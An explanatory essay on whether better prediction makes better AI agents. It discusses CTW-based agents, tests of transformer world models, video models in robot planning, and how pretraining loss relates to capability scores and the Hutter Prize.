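CTW predicts each bit from the bits just before it. It doesn't know how many of those bits matter, so it mixes the predictions of every tree-shaped rule up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to simpler rules. Some rules ignore the past and others look back as far as the depth allows. In each context, a rule estimates the probability of a 1 as

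(number of 1s so far + ½) / (number of bits so far + 1).

Suppose a 0 is followed by the eight bits 10101010. A rule that ignores the order of the bits has counted four 1s and four 0s, so it predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability 1/2. It needed 9.9 bits to encode the eight. A second rule uses the previous bit. A 1 has followed a 0 four times out of four, so this rule gives a probability of 4.5/5 = 0.9 that the next bit will be 1, and it needed only 3.7 bits. If the two rules started with equal weights, the second now has 70 times the weight of the first, and their mixture gives a probability of about 89% that the next bit will be 1.

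CTW is fast because it can mix all 458,330 trees of depth five or less by updating six sets of counts per bit. Veness and colleagues adapted it to predict only the percepts, using the agent's actions as context.

They also proved a practical version of Solomonoff's guarantee. If the mixture contains a model that matches the environment exactly and has weight w, the total squared error of its predictions is at most −ln w. For a weight of 1/1,000, this limit is 6.9 over the agent's whole life. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, it contains no good model. For example, a tree that uses only the last 30 bits can't take account of something the agent saw 200 bits ago, however good the search is.

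The search chooses which actions to try much as tree search in Go programs does, but it draws each percept from the CTW model and averages the total rewards out to the horizon. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the search always has a provisional best action, which improves with time. The model's weights also change within each simulated future, so in principle the agent can choose an action to gain information.

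One of the test games is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random, except that he repeats rock after winning with it. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The best plan is to play scissors against the random moves. Scissors scores zero on average there, like any other choice, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent can then win the next round with paper. This plan averages 0.25 points per round. An agent that predicts the opponent equally well but looks only one round ahead rates all three choices equally on the random moves. If it breaks ties at random, it averages 0.1.

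MC-AIXI-CTW came close to the best possible score in this game and in several others, including tic-tac-toe and a three-card form of poker. It played far from perfectly in a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, but its score improved with more experience and with more simulations per move.

Changing the number of simulations in the Pac-Man runs changes the planner but not the predictor or the reward, so those runs show a real effect of planning. The group also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two older agents, but these differ from it in both prediction and planning, so its better results can't be attributed specifically to either one. The later Atari experiments with *Compress and Control* are a better test of prediction, since changing only the compressor raised Pong scores from very poor to nearly perfect. This is some of the most direct evidence for conclusion (b).

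### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A predictor can be almost perfect on typical data and still be a poor guide when something unusual happens. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained the networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, a trained network produced legal turns almost 100% of the time and usually found a valid route.

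Without changing the network, Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by occasionally replacing its chosen turn with another legal one, as if a street were closed. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. A route of 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one detour, so if the routes were about that long, the network hardly ever recovered from one.

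They also reconstructed the street map that the network's routes implied, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A network can predict the next turn well without a correct map, because many intersections allow the same turns. This is even clearer in Connect Four, where a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that ignores the board will make legal moves for most of the game.

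A better test is whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection. If the routes have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The network should also allow different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. Networks that predicted the next turn almost perfectly often failed these tests.

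Networks trained on random wandering coped with detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes. Drivers who always take the shortest route seldom show what to do after a wrong turn, so a network can compress their routes well without learning how to recover from one. On-policy prediction has the same problem, except that the agent chooses the data instead of taxi drivers.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, but its outputs didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fit them also changed with the sample of solar systems. Predicting orbits had not given the network a law it could reuse for a related task.

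Neither study measured how much reward an agent earned. A satnav that recalculated the route after every detour would easily pass this test, but a planner that relied on the first network's map would sometimes route a taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

### Video models inside a planning loop

A similar question applies to video models used in robotics. These models can predict what a robot would see after a sequence of movements, so the robot can compare several sequences before it moves. Developers have usually judged the models by how realistic their videos look.

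*World-in-World* (2025) tests video models by whether a robot using them completes its task. It runs each model with the same planning procedure and set of commands in four simulated environments. The tasks include recognising objects, finding a place shown in a picture, and handling objects with a robot arm. After each action the robot gets a new observation and plans again, so the model's mistakes affect what the robot sees next.

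How well the video followed the robot's commands mattered more than how good it looked, and better-looking video did not guarantee more success. Suppose a robot looking for a mug can turn left towards a table or right towards a sofa. A model that produces blurry video is good enough for this choice if it shows the table on the left and the sofa on the right, but a model that shows a beautiful sofa whichever way the robot turns is useless. The second model fails for the same reason as the one in the earlier example, which predicted 999 bits perfectly but missed the one that decided the reward.

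*World-in-World* found that training a video model further on records of actions and their outcomes improved success more than replacing it with a larger, more powerful video generator. Generating more predictions before each decision also improved success substantially. The experiment doesn't show whether more data or more planning helps more in general, because that depends on how much of each a developer already has.

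The results are good evidence against using visual quality as a stand-in for usefulness, but weaker evidence against prediction in Hutter's sense. A model that ignores the robot's commands predicts badly *given those commands*, so it would need more bits to encode a record of actions and observations. However, many more of the record's bits would depend on textures and lighting than on which way the robot turned.

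### Code length and benchmark scores

There is much more data on language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bits per character that about 30 public models needed to encode text, and compared them with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95, so bits per character accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in scores (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

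This is impressive support for the idea behind the Hutter Prize, at least for answering questions. But Huang and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in size, training data and design. Doubling a model's training data, for example, may both help it compress text better and add facts needed for the benchmarks. The benchmarks also tested question answering rather than long series of actions in an environment that responds.

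OpenAI published a similar comparison across its own models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, defends a view close to Hutter's. He writes that the various methods for building AI are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and he proposes *log-perplexity* as a common measure of progress.

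This is the pretraining loss, the average code length per token in nats, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI measured it on part of its own code that the models had not seen. The figures in the first two columns come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Loss (bits per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
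|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| A later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |

The change applies to every token, so it adds up even though it looks small next to the difference in what these models can do. Over 1,000 tokens, the last model needs about 330 fewer bits than GPT-3.5.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the research organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

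OpenAI tested its models on the same data, but the models differed in almost every way, possibly including the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a text into 250 tokens that take 1.3 bits each, and another into 200 tokens that take 1.5 bits each. The second has the higher loss per token but needs only 300 bits for the whole text, compared with 325 for the first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

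### The same loss and very different ability

After pretraining, developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a program that passes its tests or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the piece in reply to Pachocki and published Anthropic's losses alongside it.

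The two stages make it possible to compare models with nearly the same pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists these figures, with ability measured by a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

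From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028, fourteen times as much, but the index rose by only 10 points. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The o1 and o3 models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which GPT-4o does not do by default. This lets them try an approach, check it and start again, much as a planner compares possible futures. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. So the reward training and the planning changed while the pretrained predictor stayed about as good as before.

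GPT-4.5 is the better case for conclusion (b). It is larger than GPT-4o, predicts text better and scores 10 points higher, without the reward-trained reasoning of o1 and o3. We can't credit all 10 points to lower loss, because the training data and later training may also have differed. Still, the table doesn't suggest that prediction is unimportant.

The same pattern appears over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

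Tools add another difficulty. A model that can run a calculator will multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly whether or not it could have predicted the digits. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, which gives it new data from the environment. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model use it, and the *harness*, the software around the model, lets the model apply it to a task. A score for the whole agent combines the effects of all three.

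METR's *time horizons* are scores of this kind. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year.

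*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's trend after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

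Loss and time horizons both improved quickly in 2026, as Pachocki's view would predict. But if loss alone drove ability, ability should have improved at least somewhat faster once loss began to fall seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

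In December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis that could explain this. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, which would keep the overall trend smooth.

It fits with what the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist found in Epoch AI's index (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was almost flat when its rate of improvement doubled. The loss fell sharply more than a year later, and gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this fall too may have an ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining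 for two years, so the fall could reflect two years of research taking effect at once, followed by larger training runs on spare computing power.

### Separating loss from everything else

Ivanov tried to separate the effect of prediction from other improvements with statistics. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text written after its training, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted the formula

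ability = a + b × loss + c × release date.

Here b is the change in ability associated with loss among models released at the same time, and c is the yearly improvement at the same loss. Ability, measured on Epoch AI's index, rose by 6.9 points a year at fixed loss, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that recent models look better on OpenAI's test because they train on more code.

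In this formula, loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation. The release date stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, including reward training, longer reasoning and better choice of data, so the figures don't support crediting half of the progress to prediction and half to rewards. Models with lower loss also tend to be larger, and larger models may learn more from rewards. Nineteen models are too few to separate these explanations. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to the strongest commercial models.

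He also points out that loss can be a poor measure of ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on that text is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but oaoage reports that Anthropic has a more practical worry. If governments or companies limited how low a model's loss could go, developers could raise the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test, and could turn to reinforcement learning for further gains.

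Pachocki's claim that other methods "harness" a compressor is compatible with nearly all of this. An untrained network outputs random tokens, so in reinforcement learning it would almost never solve a programming task and earn a reward to learn from. A good predictor may therefore be necessary in practice for a good agent of this kind. But GPT-4o and o3 started from equally good predictors, and o3 became a much better agent.

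### The contest and mainstream AI

The Hutter Prize has directly rewarded better predictors for twenty years. Gwern, a writer on AI, argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that it has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI". Its most lasting contribution may be enwik8 and enwik9, which other researchers use as test files.

Gwern agrees with Hutter that counting the program's size in the score is an elegant way to stop cheating, but argues that it also keeps out the models that have driven progress. By this scoring, Gwern writes, a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". Suppose a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. On enwik9, it saves 1.25 MB but adds a million megabytes of program size. The larger model would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to break even.

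When contests relax these limits, other methods win. In 2021, Fabrice Bellard's program nncp beat the hand-tuned compressor CMIX on enwik9, using a transformer with 56 million parameters and a single graphics processor. The file was the same, so the ranking changed because of the hardware and the learning method it allowed.

Hutter defends the limits on the Human Knowledge Compression Contest page. The usual way to test a model is to train it on one set of data and score it on another, but he gives several reasons not to trust this:

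- The two sets may overlap. If someone downloads all the images on the internet and splits them at random, most will be in both sets.
- Entrants can hide the test data in their program, and a secret test set may leak.
- Entrants can adjust a program to the test by repeatedly checking its score.
- If the test comes from Wikipedia, a huge network may have trained on all of Wikipedia already.

Hutter suspects that very large networks may "only appear better" than the prize's records for reasons like these. His alternatives are to train the network as it compresses, as some entrants do, or to use a larger body of text.

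Hutter also can't give the program's size less weight in the score. If each byte of the program counted as half a byte, an entrant could move the 110 MB archive into the program and score 55 MB without predicting any better. Counting program bytes at anything less than full weight would reward the same move.

Gwern proposes testing programs on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would train on a public copy of Wikipedia and submit a finished program. The organisers would run every program on the same hardware and score how well it predicts the edits of the following month or year. Entrants couldn't store those edits in their programs in advance, so program size would no longer need to count.

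Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 1/2 and a new program gives it 3/4, the new program saves log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 bits and gets credit for them. A program that only copies the champion gets no credit. Small teams could then contribute a single good idea without first building a model as large as the champion's.

The proposal deals with most of Hutter's objections, and it tests something closer to what an agent needs. To predict which articles will change, a program has to model something about how the world is changing. But the proposal drops the penalty for complexity that ties the prize to Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's theories. Entrants could also edit Wikipedia to match their programs' predictions, which is impossible with a fixed file from 2006. Gwern would remove vandalism and obvious edit wars, but that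 might not catch an entrant who makes dull, reasonable edits.

The prize's lack of influence is weak evidence about whether better prediction leads to better action. Language models are trained on nearly the same quantity that Hutter chose in 2006, and they became the centre of the field without his limits. Gwern's contest would measure that quantity better, but it would still have no planner and no reward, so the same doubts would apply to its winners as to GPT-4.5.

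### Changing one thing at a time

A proper test of conclusion (b) needs control over all three parts of the agent. It could use a simulated office in which an agent has to find documents, write to colleagues and fix software. The researchers would save copies of one language model at different points in its pretraining, with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on the same text. They would then run three comparisons:

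1. **Predictor.** Give every copy the same reward training, tools and amount of reasoning, and compare how many tasks it completes.
2. **Planner.** Take one copy and let it consider 10, 100 or 1,000 possible courses of action before each step.
3. **Reward.** Keep the copy and the planner, but train with different rewards, such as passing automatic tests or satisfying a careful human judge. Score every version by whether it did what the user wanted.

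Three settings for each part make 27 combinations, all worth testing because the effect of one part may depend on the others. Suppose an agent with a weak predictor completes 20% of tasks with little search and 25% with a lot, while an agent with a strong predictor completes 30% and 60%. Adding only the better predictor to the weakest agent gains 10 percentage points, and adding only the extra search gains 5. Adding both gains 40, and there is no single correct way to divide the remaining 25 between them.

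In the first comparison, a copy with lower loss may learn faster from the same reward training, because it succeeds more often and so has more successes to learn from. That is a real benefit of prediction, but it differs from making better choices with the same planner. The researchers could separate the two effects by also testing the copies before any reward training, with a fixed search program choosing their actions.

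They should also measure code length separately for what follows the agent's usual actions and what follows randomly chosen ones. The taxi networks would have scored almost perfectly on the first measure, but the second would have revealed their errors. If the second measure predicts success much better than the first, developers could try to improve it directly.

Patel and Han (2026) used a smaller grid of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from different years, kept the amount of computation fixed, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't rank the models by loss on a fixed set of text because the training data differed. Better data was worth 12 times as much computation, and better model designs 3.7 times as much, up to the largest training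 runs they tried. Those runs were small by current standards, but the same method could be used with planners and rewards in place of designs and data.
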